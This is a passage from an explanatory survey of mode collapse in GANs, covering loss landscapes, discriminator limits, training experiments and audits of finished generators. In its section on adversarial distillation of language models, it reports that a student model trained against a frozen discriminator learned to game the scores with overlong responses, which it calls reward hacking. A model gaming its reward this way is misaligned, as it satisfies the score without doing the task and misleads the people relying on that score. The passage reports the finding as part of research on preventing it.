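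To test whether neural networks get stuck, Sun and colleagues trained small ones on 100 real numbers in two clusters, around 0 and 4. With the original objective (in its non-saturating form), the generated samples gathered near 0. After 2,800 steps, the discriminator's probabilities were about 1/3 at 0 and 1 at 4, as in the two-point calculation. Training eventually escaped this state, but with narrower networks it failed to cover both clusters within 5,000 steps in two of five runs.

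The problem was worse when the clusters were unequal. If two thirds of the data are in one cluster, L is about −1.12 when the generator produces only that cluster, a deeper minimum than the −0.95 for equal clusters. Training with the original objective ended at this value and omitted the smaller cluster. Similarly, when handwritten sevens outnumbered fives by at least four to one, the generator drew only sevens. This pattern is the worst for trust, since reviewers are least likely to notice that a rare kind of data is missing.

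These experiments are small, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that bad minima always trap a GAN. Random batches, wide networks, well-chosen learning rates and longer training can all help a GAN avoid or escape them. The researchers think this is one reason the minima are hard to detect in practice.

### What the relativistic loss changes

The relativistic loss replaces the two separate averages with

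E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))],

where, as before, a high score D means "generated". The discriminator now has to score a generated sample above a particular real one, and a single boundary for all samples is no longer enough. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2019), in *On Relativistic f-Divergences*, proved that with the best discriminator this objective measures a proper divergence, so it reaches its lowest value only when the generated distribution matches the data.

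Sun and colleagues proved that from any arrangement of generated samples there is a continuous path to full coverage along which the loss never rises. The exact loss in their theorem is

(1/n)·[f(D(y1) − D(x1)) + … + f(D(yn) − D(xn))].

It pairs the samples one to one. The discriminator compares y1 only with x1, y2 only with x2, and the pairs never change.

In the two-point example with both samples on x1, the first pair has a score difference of 0 and contributes −0.35 to the loss. The discriminator can separate the second pair completely, so that pair contributes nothing. If y2 moves into empty space, the loss stays at −0.35 until y2 reaches x2, where it drops to −0.69. If y1 moves instead, the loss first rises to 0. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some path avoids a rise.

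In the general proof, an arrow runs from each real sample xi to the real sample that yi, the generated sample paired with xi, occupies. If the arrows form a closed loop, no discriminator can score every generated sample in it above its paired real sample, because the scores would have to keep rising around the loop and still return to their starting value. Each sample in a loop lowers the loss by (log 2)/n. Generated samples outside the loops can move away without changing the loss until they complete a new loop.

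Developers, however, pair samples at random instead of keeping fixed pairs. The relativistic loss averages over independent draws of z and x, so each real sample is compared with many generated ones over a training run. Jolicoeur-Martineau showed that random pairs and the average over all possible pairs in a batch both give unbiased estimates of the same loss. Averaging over all pairs gives less variance, but it takes more computation and did not give better results.

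With all four pairs in the two-point example, the barrier returns:

| Position of y2, with y1 on x1 | Original loss | Relativistic, fixed pairs | Relativistic, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On x1 | −0.95 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| In empty space | −0.69 | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| On x2 | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The last column follows from counting pairs. With both generated samples on x1, two of the four pairs have a score difference of 0, and the discriminator can separate the other two. When y2 moves off x1, only one pair still has a difference of 0, which halves the size of the loss. The barrier is a quarter of the loss's range, compared with about a fifth for the original loss. So the theorem cannot hold in general for the averaged loss, and pairing alone does not remove the bad minimum.

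Sun and colleagues acknowledged a gap of this kind, since their theorem assumes distinct real samples, while training reuses each real sample with fresh latent vectors. They left extending the theorem to this case for future work. Huang and colleagues write the loss in its averaged form and cite the theorem as showing that this loss has no minima that drop modes, but the theorem does not prove this. They add that gradient descent may not find a descending path even where one exists.

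The relativistic loss may still help in practice. It escaped collapse about three times as fast in Sun and colleagues' two-cluster runs, and Huang and colleagues found that it covered more modes than the standard loss under the same penalties. But the landscape proof does not explain an advantage that persists when the pairs are random. It also does not apply to the Wasserstein GAN, whose loss has no upper bound unless a further constraint limits the discriminator.

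### The limited power of a finite discriminator

The minima above exist even if the discriminator can be any continuous function. A real discriminator has a limited number of weights, p, which allows another kind of omission. Arora, Ge and colleagues proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) that a generator can produce only about p·log(p)/ε² distinct samples and still have every discriminator of this size give real and generated samples average scores within ε of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

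The generator in the proof returns only a fixed set of m real samples, drawn at random, each equally often. For one discriminator chosen before the samples are drawn, the average score over those samples will probably be close to its average over all real data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two averages differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²).

The same m samples have to work for every discriminator at once. Suppose for simplicity that a computer stores each weight in 16 bits, so that there are at most 2^(16p) different discriminators. The probability that at least one of them has an error above ε is then no more than

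2·2^(16p)·exp(−2mε²).

This falls below 1 once m exceeds about 5.5·p/ε², so at least one set of m samples must satisfy them all, including any discriminator trained specifically against this generator.

Arora and colleagues allow the weights to take any value within a bounded range. They assume that a small change in the weights changes the scores only a little, so a fine grid of weight settings can stand in for the full range. The logarithm in their result comes from the size of this grid. They also need a bounded objective. The common variant log(δ + (1 − δ)P), with a small positive δ, is bounded, whereas the original log P goes to minus infinity as P approaches 0.

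Giving the discriminator more real images does not remove the limit. Every available discriminator already gives the m samples the same average score as the real data distribution, so more real images would not help any of them tell the two apart.

For a discriminator with 25 million weights, roughly the size that Huang and colleagues use, the simplified calculation gives a bound of about 14 billion images at ε = 0.1. The theorem therefore shows that a generator with 14 billion images could satisfy such a discriminator. Fewer might be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that ten thousand faces would be. Arora and colleagues are concerned that the number of modes may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, in which case even 14 billion images would miss most of them.

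A simpler limit applies to rare data, however large the discriminator is. If a category makes up 1% of the data and the generator omits it but reproduces everything else in the right proportions, the discriminator's average scores on real and generated data, on a scale from 0 to 1, can differ by at most 0.01, even if it detects the omitted category perfectly.

### Why a successful end to training does not prove coverage

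Arora and colleagues proved that a generator can produce only a limited set of samples at an approximate equilibrium where the discriminator does no better than guess, so a guessing discriminator doesn't show that training has succeeded. They combine about p·log(p)/ε² generators, each of which returns almost the same sample every time, and choose among them at random. Against this mixture, a discriminator that always answers 1/2 is within ε of the best possible, and the generators also can't gain more than ε by changing.

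A single network can replace the whole mixture by using part of its random input to select which sample to return. It needs one more layer and on the order of p² weights, up to logarithmic factors and a dependence on ε. The proof assumes that each original generator can concentrate its output around any chosen point.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, gives two possible causes for a small difference in discriminator scores. The generator's distribution may be close to the data, or the available discriminators may be too weak to detect how it differs. A developer cannot tell which from the final score. Human inspection may have the same weakness. Arora and colleagues suggest that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, samples that such networks cannot distinguish from real data would also look realistic to people, even if the generator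 has not learned the full distribution.

These are existence proofs, so they don't show that gradient training finds such generators. In a follow-up, Arora and Zhang looked for evidence of limited variety by counting near-duplicates in the output of trained generators.

Duplicates can also serve as a training signal. Lin and colleagues proposed PacGAN, in which the discriminator judges several samples together, so it can penalize the generator for repetition within a group. This should work best when collapse is severe, because two independent samples from a generator with m equally common outputs coincide with probability 1/m, which is negligible when m is a few billion.

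### Discriminators that do guarantee coverage

Making the discriminator more powerful creates a different problem, because an unrestricted discriminator can perfectly separate two finite batches even when both come from the same source. This is possible because, in high dimensions, independent samples from the same bell-shaped distribution lie far apart. Arora and colleagues showed that the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance both fail in this way unless the number of samples is enormous. With fewer samples, either measure would give a無perfect score to a generator that had memorised the training set and a poor score to one that reproduced the true distribution exactly.

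In *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) proposed preventing such omissions by choosing a family of generators first and then designing discriminators for it. These discriminators need to detect only the kinds of error that those generators can make. They are designed so that a small difference between their average scores on real and generated data guarantees a small Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This distance grows with how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so a generator that is close enough to the data must contain most of the well-separated modes.

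Very simple discriminators, which take a weighted sum of the inputs and set negative results to zero, can distinguish Gaussian distributions in d dimensions. If the distributions are equally wide in all directions, the largest score difference is at least the Wasserstein distance divided by √d, up to a constant. For MNIST digits √d is 28, so the score difference can be much smaller than the distance, but it can't be zero if the distributions differ.

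Bai and colleagues used discriminators with one extra layer and a special structure to extend the guarantee to invertible neural generators, whose input can be recovered from their output. Such a generator can have exponentially many modes, and if the score difference is small enough, most of them must be present. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' result, because an invertible generator spreads its output over the whole space and cannot return only a fixed list of samples.

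The guarantee is weaker for rare modes. For invertible generators, the score difference is at least the square of the Wasserstein distance, up to factors that depend on the networks. Omitting a mode that holds 1% of the data and lies one unit from the rest produces a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.01. The guaranteed difference in scores is only on the order of 0.0001, which a developer could easily mistake for sampling noise.

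Invertible generators are also a poor match for images, which seem to lie near thin surfaces. Bai and colleagues proved a related result for generators whose output lies on such a surface, if different latent vectors always give different outputs. Their main analysis assumes that some generator in the family can match the data exactly, and that training makes the score difference small, as measured by an optimal discriminator.

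The last assumption often fails. Developers balance the two networks during training, so the reported loss is usually not the loss against the best available discriminator. Bai and colleagues note that a well-trained discriminator can often still distinguish a finished GAN's samples from real data, as Arjovsky and Bottou's did. Bai and colleagues therefore conjecture that missing variety in practice comes mainly from poor optimisation and less from discriminators' limited power. Their experiments on synthetic data support this but do not establish it for large image generators.

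## Controlled experiments on what makes training fail

To find out which part of a method makes training fail, researchers train several GANs that differ in one respect and compare the results. Huang and colleagues did this in January 2025 with two losses and two gradient penalties, on a dataset in which a classifier can count the missing modes.

### Stability and coverage on Stacked MNIST

Each Stacked MNIST image combines three random MNIST digits, one each in the red, green and blue channels. The 1,000 possible combinations, from 000 to 999, are equally common, and each counts as a mode. An MNIST classifier identifies the three digits in every generated image, which shows how many combinations the generator produces and how often it produces each. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far these frequencies are from equal. It is 0 when every combination is equally common, and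 log 1000, about 6.9, when the generator produces only one.

Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of small network with four objectives:

| Loss | Penalties | Modes produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 only | Training diverged | – |
| Ordinary | R1 only | Training diverged | – |

Adding R2 made training stable with either loss, but only the relativistic loss gave full coverage. The generator trained with the ordinary loss and both penalties still dropped 307 modes, so stability and coverage are separate problems.

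The KL divergence shows that this generator also produced some of its 693 modes much more often than others. An even spread over 693 modes would give a divergence of log(1000/693), or about 0.37. The measured value is 0.927, the same as for an even spread over only 396 modes. For the generator with the relativistic loss, the equivalent number of modes is 925.

The landscape proof that Huang and colleagues cite for the relativistic loss does not cover random pairing, so this experiment is better evidence for the loss than the proof is. But the experiment is small, with one result for each objective. It also has no run with R2 alone, so it can't show whether training needs both penalties or only R2.

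### Why R1 alone failed

Near the equilibrium, training with the R1 penalty provably converges with either loss, but both of Huang and colleagues' runs with R1 alone diverged early. Varying the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 100 did not stabilise the run with the relativistic loss.

The proofs don't rule this out, because training starts far from the equilibrium, when the generated images look nothing like digits. R1 keeps the discriminator's gradient small on real images, but a powerful discriminator can be flat there and very steep around the generated ones. In the failed runs, its gradient on generated images exploded. The generator learns from this gradient, so its updates became useless. R2 limits the gradient on generated images, and with both penalties, the average squared gradient norms on real and generated images were roughly equal even early in training.

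Huang and colleagues offer this as an explanation but concede that a theoretical analysis is difficult. They cite earlier studies of discriminators memorising real samples, and those studies found the same exploding gradients with R1 alone.

Distance from the equilibrium can't be the whole explanation, because every run starts far from it and many runs with R1 alone succeed. StyleGAN, a series of face generators that long set the standard for GANs, uses the ordinary loss with R1. When Huang and colleagues removed StyleGAN2's special features, the network still trained stably on faces with R1 alone. The dataset isn't the whole explanation either, since they list StyleGAN2 as covering 940 of the 1,000 modes on Stacked MNIST.

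Whether training fails seems to depend on the combination of network and data. Huang and colleagues found another example when they applied the penalties only once every eight batches to save computation. This made the FID slightly worse on photographs, but training failed completely on Stacked MNIST and on several two-dimensional toy datasets. Settings that work on faces may therefore fail on other data.

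### Whether GANs need to be hard to train

Huang and colleagues argue that GANs need not be hard to train, and that a well-behaved loss makes the many special techniques in leading designs unnecessary. To support this, they rebuilt StyleGAN2 step by step and measured each version on FFHQ-256, a dataset of 256 × 256 pixel face photographs. Each version trained until the discriminator had processed 5 million real images.

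| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Ten special features removed, R1 kept | 12.46 |
| Relativistic loss with R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| Modern residual blocks in both networks | 9.95 |
| Wider blocks with grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

StyleGAN2 gives its discriminator a measure of how varied each batch is, so that it can penalise repetition. This is one of the ten features, and an example of what they mean by unnecessary techniques. In earlier work by other researchers, the measure had raised coverage of Stacked MNIST only from 857 to 881 modes.

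The new loss accounts for 0.81 of the 5.41 points gained between the stripped network and the final one. The rest came from the newer architecture. Huang and colleagues reply that stable training allowed them to modernise the architecture. This is plausible, but the sequence doesn't include the new architecture with the old loss, so we can't tell from it whether the new loss was necessary.

The final model, R3GAN, reached an FID of 2.75 after training for 200 million images with tuned settings, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The comparison at 5 million images, 7.05 against 7.52, is a more cautious measure of the improvement because R3GAN mostly used StyleGAN2's settings there.

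Researchers in this field can easily mistake gains from tuning for progress. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic and colleagues compared several GAN losses using a large search over settings and multiple random seeds. They found that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts.

R3GAN still needs considerable tuning. Five settings, including the learning rate and the weight of the penalties, change on a schedule early in training. The starting penalty weight is 0.05 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories, and 150, or 3,000 times as much, for FFHQ-256. A common value for one optimiser setting caused instability on ImageNet. Training failed with one standard 16-bit number format but worked with another.

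The claim that GANs need not be hard to train is therefore better supported for their design than for their settings. Huang and colleagues showed that a GAN can train well on several datasets without most of the special features, but a developer with a new dataset must still find a suitable penalty weight and schedule. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on ImageNet above 64 × 64 pixels or on large-scale generation from text.

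### Looking ahead and stopping early

In 2016, Metz and colleagues introduced unrolled GANs to prevent training failure. In these models, the generator's gradient includes the effect of the discriminator's next few updates, so the generator gains less by moving all its samples to whichever cluster the discriminator currently scores best. On a ring of Gaussian clusters, where an ordinary GAN kept moving from one cluster to another, the unrolled GAN spread its samples over all of them.

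*On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (2017) compares ordinary training, unrolled training and training against an optimal discriminator. The generator is a mixture of Gaussians on a line, and the discriminator selects intervals to mark where real samples are more common than generated ones. If an interval lies entirely where generated samples are more common than real ones, gradient steps shrink it until it has zero length. It then gives the generator no gradient and can never grow again. This failure, called discriminator collapse, can happen when the discriminator takes many steps against a fixed generator, so taking more discriminator steps is not a reliable substitute for using an optimal discriminator. The StyleGAN series and R3GAN use gradient penalties instead of unrolling.

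Training can also fail very late. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, a large image generator trained on ImageNet, whose training eventually collapsed. The singular values of the generator's weights, which measure how strongly each layer can stretch its input, grew throughout training and exploded when it collapsed, but the collapse did not occur at a consistent threshold.

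Brock and colleagues resumed training with different settings from checkpoints saved 10,000 or 20,000 steps before the collapse. Lowering the generator's learning rate delayed collapse, in some cases by more than 100,000 steps, but the generator then stopped improving or slowly got worse. Taking more discriminator steps for each generator step either made no difference or delayed collapse with similar harm to the generator's performance.

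If developers can't prevent the collapse, they can stop training before it and keep an earlier checkpoint. Gao and Li (2025), in *Evolution of Discriminator and Generator Gradients in GAN Training*, propose a rule for when to stop. They describe training as a fitting phase followed by a collapse phase, and they link mode collapse to mode mixture, in which a sample blends two modes, such as a shape halfway between a 3 and an 8.

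Gao and Li's stopping rule uses the gradients of both networks. The discriminator's gradient shows where training is pushing the generated samples. The generator's gradient shows how much its output changes when the latent vector changes slightly. This matters because a generator whose output varies continuously must produce intermediate shapes between 3s and 8s, and the more abruptly it changes from one digit to the other, the fewer latent vectors give a blend. Gao and Li combine the two gradients into one measure and stop training when it indicates the change from fitting to collapse.

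Tests of the rule used synthetic data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. These datasets are much simpler than ImageNet, so the tests do not show whether the measure would have given a usable warning for BigGAN.

Early stopping takes a generator from a run that was still changing, so theorems about convergence do not describe it. Farnia and Ozdaglar's trained GANs were not at a Nash equilibrium either. The quality of an early-stopped generator depends on how the developer chose the checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest FID could easily favour a generator that has already stopped producing a rare kind of data, because rare data has little effect on the FID.

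### Repetition that survives stable training

Counting modes doesn't reveal repetition within them, such as a digit that always appears in the same handwriting. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, call this many-to-one collapse.

The experiments use two scores between 0 and 1, recall and coverage, to measure how much of the variety in the real data the generator reproduces. Recall is the fraction of real samples that fall inside the neighbourhood of at least one generated sample, where each neighbourhood reaches as far as that sample's nearest generated neighbours. Coverage is the fraction of real samples whose own neighbourhoods, drawn the same way among the real samples, contain a generated sample. If most generated samples crowd together but a few are far apart, those few have large neighbourhoods and can raise recall considerably,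 but they add much less to coverage.

Lin and colleagues trained small networks on points spread evenly around a ring. Adding R1 to an ordinary GAN raised recall from 0.75 to 0.95, but coverage only from 0.34 to 0.37, and the generated samples still crowded onto short arcs. In another experiment, with several Gaussian clusters, they describe the GAN with R1 as reaching every cluster. Its recall was only 0.27, so this description is based more on the plot than on the score.

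They also tried R3GAN's relativistic loss on toy data and found the same crowding, though they support this only with plots, not recall or coverage scores. The crowding is consistent with R3GAN's full mode count on Stacked MNIST, because that count uses a classifier that identifies digits and does not measure how varied the handwriting is.

The proposed remedy is a third network, which receives a generated sample and all the latent vectors in the batch and has to identify the vector that produced the sample. If every vector gives the same output, the third network can do no better than chance, and its average loss for a batch of 64 is log 64, or about 4.2. Training the generator to reduce this loss makes its outputs easier to tell apart. With this addition, coverage on the ring rose to 0.85.

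The loss does not require the differences to be visible or realistic, so only a separate measure of coverage can show whether variety really improved. Lin and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 with StyleGAN2 and R1:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Recall | Coverage | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.425 | 0.637 | 9.22 |
| No augmentation, with the third network | 0.423 | 0.731 | 8.60 |
| Augmentation | 0.575 | 0.780 | 3.19 |
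| Augmentation, with the third network | 0.578 | 0.784 | 3.12 |

The benefit of the third network almost disappeared in runs with augmentation, where the discriminator receives randomly altered images, for example with shifted positions or different colours. Those runs also used a weaker R1 penalty and trained for 25 million images instead of 8 million, so augmentation may not have caused the whole change.

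Lin and colleagues conclude that augmentation only masks many-to-one collapse. Their numbers fit a simpler explanation equally well: the better training procedure removed most of the collapse. To support their conclusion, they would need to show that the augmented generators still repeat themselves even though coverage no longer detects it. The toy experiments do show that training can be stable and reach nearly all of the data while the output remains repetitive.

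A low FID does not rule this out. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, 2026) reported that StyleGAN-XL, a later member of the StyleGAN series, had the lowest FID of all the methods tested on CIFAR-10, 1.86, but a recall of only 0.467. The diffusion model EDM had nearly the same FID, 1.96, and a recall of 0.618. Part of StyleGAN-XL's advantage in FID may be artificial, because its discriminator uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, and so does the FID. Huang and colleagues note that such a discriminator can improve the FID without improving the images in perceptual studies.

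### A frozen discriminator against a joint one

Some researchers blame mode collapse on the coupling between the generator and discriminator. In *ParaGAN*, Shi, Li and You (2024) observed frequent collapse when they trained GANs with large batches on many processors, so they decoupled the two networks' updates. If coupling were the main problem, a generator might do better against a frozen discriminator.

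Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared a frozen discriminator with a joint one. They trained small language models, the students, to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a larger OpenAI model that gives its users text but not the probabilities of the words. In their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), the student is the generator. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output for a score, and it learns to minimise

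−log σ(D(teacher's response) − D(student's response)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

A high score here means that a response resembles the teacher's. Apart from this change of sign, the loss is the relativistic loss, with both responses answering the same prompt. Because text consists of discrete words, the software can't compute a small change to a response as it does for pixels, so the student learns by reinforcement instead. It writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes those that score above average more likely.

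For the frozen version, Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on the teacher's responses. They then trained a discriminator on that student's output, froze it, and used its scores to train the student further. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens (words or word fragments), while the teacher's averaged about 330. The student had learned to exploit the discriminator's scores, a failure known as reward hacking. When they trained the two jointly, they found no reward hacking over thousands of steps.

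Joint training fixed the problem here. A frozen discriminator has learned only from responses the student wrote before the freeze, so its scores can be badly wrong for new kinds of response. Under joint training, an overlong response that receives a high score soon becomes a training example, and the discriminator learns to score it lower. Farnia and Ozdaglar's images deteriorated in a similar way when they froze the discriminator and kept training the generator.

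However, the joint students did not fully keep to the teacher's response length. The largest one averaged 439 tokens on the main test set, a third more than the teacher and up from 322 before training. Ye and colleagues also chose each final checkpoint partly by whether its response length was acceptable, so their published models are not independent evidence that joint training controls length.

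Joint training also worked only when the two networks were well matched. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, produced the scores below by rating each response against a reference answer. A score of 50 means the two were equal in quality.

| Training of the student with 7 billion weights | Main test set | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without preparing the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
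| GAD without preparing the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| GAD with a discriminator twice as large | 50.5 | 49.9 |

When the discriminator had no prior training, GAD did worse than plain fine-tuning. A larger discriminator did not help this student and lowered a smaller student's score by about a point. Arjovsky and Bottou had found, working with images, that a stronger discriminator can give the generator worse corrections. The relativistic loss again did better than the ordinary one, by 1.0 to 1.5 points for the smaller student.

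A student that avoids reward hacking can still miss some of the teacher's range. Ye and colleagues also ran a toy experiment in which the teacher's answers were numbers from 0 to 9 that formed several clusters, and the student could produce only one bell curve. Fine-tuning spread the student's answers over all the clusters, while GAD concentrated them on the clusters the student could imitate well. Ye and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a small model does better to imitate part of a teacher well than all of it badly. But it is also mode dropping, which is a problem for anyone who needs the student to reproduce the teacher's full range.

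Joint training has its own weakness, which Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) studied in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. In GAD, the discriminator trains only on the student's latest responses. If the student stops making a mistake, the discriminator stops training on it and may no longer penalise it when it returns. A digit GAN that alternates between generating ones and sevens has the same problem.

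Ma and colleagues therefore filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the previous 16 steps. The student still learned only from its new responses. In their example, the teacher chooses answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student currently does the reverse. The best discriminator's score for a response is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, plus a constant, so A scores log 16, or 2.77, higher than B. If the student's earlier responses were evenly split between A and B, mixing them in reduces the difference to 2.01. A still scores higher, but the scores depend less on the student's latest state.

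This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD for two students and three judging models. Scores rose in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but the combinations share prompts and so are not independent. The experiments also partly replicate GAD, which beat plain fine-tuning by an average of 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge.

In one run, Ma and colleagues also tracked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above the student's new one. With GAD, this accuracy fell below one half, which is worse than guessing, at six points in 748 updates. With the older responses mixed in, this happened once. Each version of the student writes its own responses, so the steadier accuracy may come from the discriminator, the student, or both.

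## What audits of finished generators find missing

An auditor who receives a finished generator usually has no record of its training, but can still draw any number of samples and compare them with real data. Most published comparisons rely on the FID, which can miss large differences.

### What the FID cannot register

The FID compares only the means and covariances of image features from the Inception network. Suppose the network returned a single feature, with the value −1 for half of the real images and 1 for the other half. This feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the feature of the generated images follows a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the FID is zero, even though 38% of the generated images lie within half a unit of 0, where there are no real images.

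Chen (2026) proves in *What FID Hides* that whenever the features of the real data vary at all, some different distribution has the same mean and covariance, and so an FID of zero. Chen also started from 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs. (The real photographs score badly because 512 images are too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features.) The experiment shows that images can have a low FID and still look like noise, but it does not show that generators usually produce such images, because ordinary GAN training does not optimize FID this directly.

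The FID detects large omissions. Chen used it as a statistical test on samples of only 200 images, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were missing, the FID detected the loss in 93% of trials and recall detected it in 10%. When Chen instead moved every image's features 5% closer to their average, which made the images slightly more alike, the FID detected the change in 8% of trials and recall in 68%.

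A missing class is easy to detect when it shifts the average. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that removed half of the largest of ten clusters. Standard kernel metrics, which compare samples pair by pair, detected the loss, but missed it once the experimenters corrected the shift in the mean. When the experimenters removed half of the cluster that moved the mean least, every test, including one based on the Fréchet distance, had a low detection rate.

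Omitting a rare group adds little to a generator's FID. If the group makes up a share p of the data and its average features lie a distance d from those of the rest, omitting it moves the mean by pd and adds p²d² to the FID. That is 0.01·d² for a tenth of the data, but only 0.0001·d² for 1%. The covariance part shrinks at about the same rate as p falls. A difference this small would disappear in the ordinary variation of training. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) found that StyleGAN's FID often changed by up to 14% from one training iteration to the next.

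### Where the FID and other judgements disagree

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four versions of StyleGAN trained on faces. One produced good faces with limited variety, and another produced varied faces that were nearly all broken, yet their FIDs were almost equal. A third version had the best FID of the four despite visible distortions in its faces.

Human judges disagree with the FID in the other direction too. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a finding by Stein and colleagues that the FID underrates diffusion models on faces. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes a large human study, apparently the source of that finding, in which the FID did not correlate strongly with how well people could tell generated images from real ones. In a much smaller test, reported in *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025), 30 people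 compared collages from a diffusion model with collages from a fast generator that imitated it. They chose almost at random, although the FIDs differed.

A generator with a better FID can also produce data that are worse for analysis. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) compares a variational autoencoder (VAE) with a simple Gaussian model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. A VAE learns by compressing and rebuilding images. The VAE's images look more realistic and have the better FID, 72.02 against 192.39. But regressions on the VAE's data gave some coefficients the wrong sign, which did not happen with the Gaussian model's data.

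*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) shows four cases in which a StyleGAN with mode collapse on a class received a better FID for that class than one that produced varied images. With features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, the varied model scored better than the collapsed one (39.37 against 41.20, where lower is better). An audit's result therefore depends on the network that supplies the features as well as on the formula.

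### Counting duplicates

A generator with few distinct outputs must soon repeat itself. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, based a test on this. They drew a batch of samples, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any pair showed practically the same image. They repeated this with different batch sizes to find the size at which half of the batches contained a duplicate.

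A batch of s samples has about s²/2 pairs. If the generator has N equally likely outputs, each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the probability of no match is about exp(−s²/(2N)). Setting this to one half gives

N = s²/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72·s².

The same formula explains the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two share a birthday about half the time, and the formula gives N = 381, close to the 365 days in a year.

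Arora and Zhang tested generators trained on the roughly 200,000 photographs in CelebA. For DCGAN, batches of about 400 faces had a 50% chance of containing a duplicate, which implies that the generator could produce about 115,000 distinct faces. Arora and Zhang squared the batch size instead, which gives 160,000, but both estimates are smaller than the training set. Batches of 640 had a 90% chance of containing a duplicate, which implies about 89,000 distinct faces, so the two measurements agree fairly well. ALI, a GAN that also learns to recover the latent vector from an image, needed batches of 1,000 to reach a 50% chance, which implies about 720,000 distinct faces.

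On CIFAR-10, a GAN given the class as an input produced repeated images in batches of 50 for cars and frogs, but not until batches reached 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. By the formula, these sizes correspond to about 1,800 distinct cars and 180,000 distinct aeroplanes, a difference that a single average over all classes would hide.

The duplicates did not resemble their nearest training images, so the generators' lack of variety did not come from simply copying the data. Arora and Zhang also found that N grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. One would expect this if the limit that Arora and colleagues had proved for finite discriminators affects generators in practice, but Arora and Zhang call their experiment crude.

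*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the birthday calculation assumes equally likely outputs. In general, two samples match with probability Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities of all outputs, so the test estimates 1/Σp², an effective number of outputs. If one face has a probability of 10%, this number is below 100, and a batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing that face at least twice, even if the generator can also produce billions of others. Arora and Zhang reply that such concentration would itself be a failure of training.

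The test also needs images sharp enough to compare. On blurry VAE faces, people could not tell whether two images were the same. From a generator of bedroom images, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern. That pattern appeared in 43 of 900 samples. If the program overlooks some duplicates, the true N is lower than the estimate.

*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaces the human check with FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and reports about 60,000 distinct faces from a generator trained on 20,000 photographs. This estimate also uses s², and the more exact formula would lower it to about 43,000. FaceNet may also match two different pictures of what looks like the same person, so the estimate is closer to a count of people than of images.

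Nor does the test detect mode dropping: a generator that draws a million different young faces and no old ones would pass.

### Objects that scenes leave out

An auditor needs categories to identify *what* is missing. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used those of a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel of an image to one of 336 kinds of object. They ran the network on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real scenes and compared the average area that each kind of object covered.

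A Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches drew too few people, cars and fences. The same design trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture. StyleGAN was much closer to the real bedrooms but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. Bau and colleagues also calculated the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, using the area covered by each type of object instead of Inception features. The distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, so coverage improved along with image quality. To measure sampling error, they compared two random sets of 10,000 real bedrooms, which differed only slightly.

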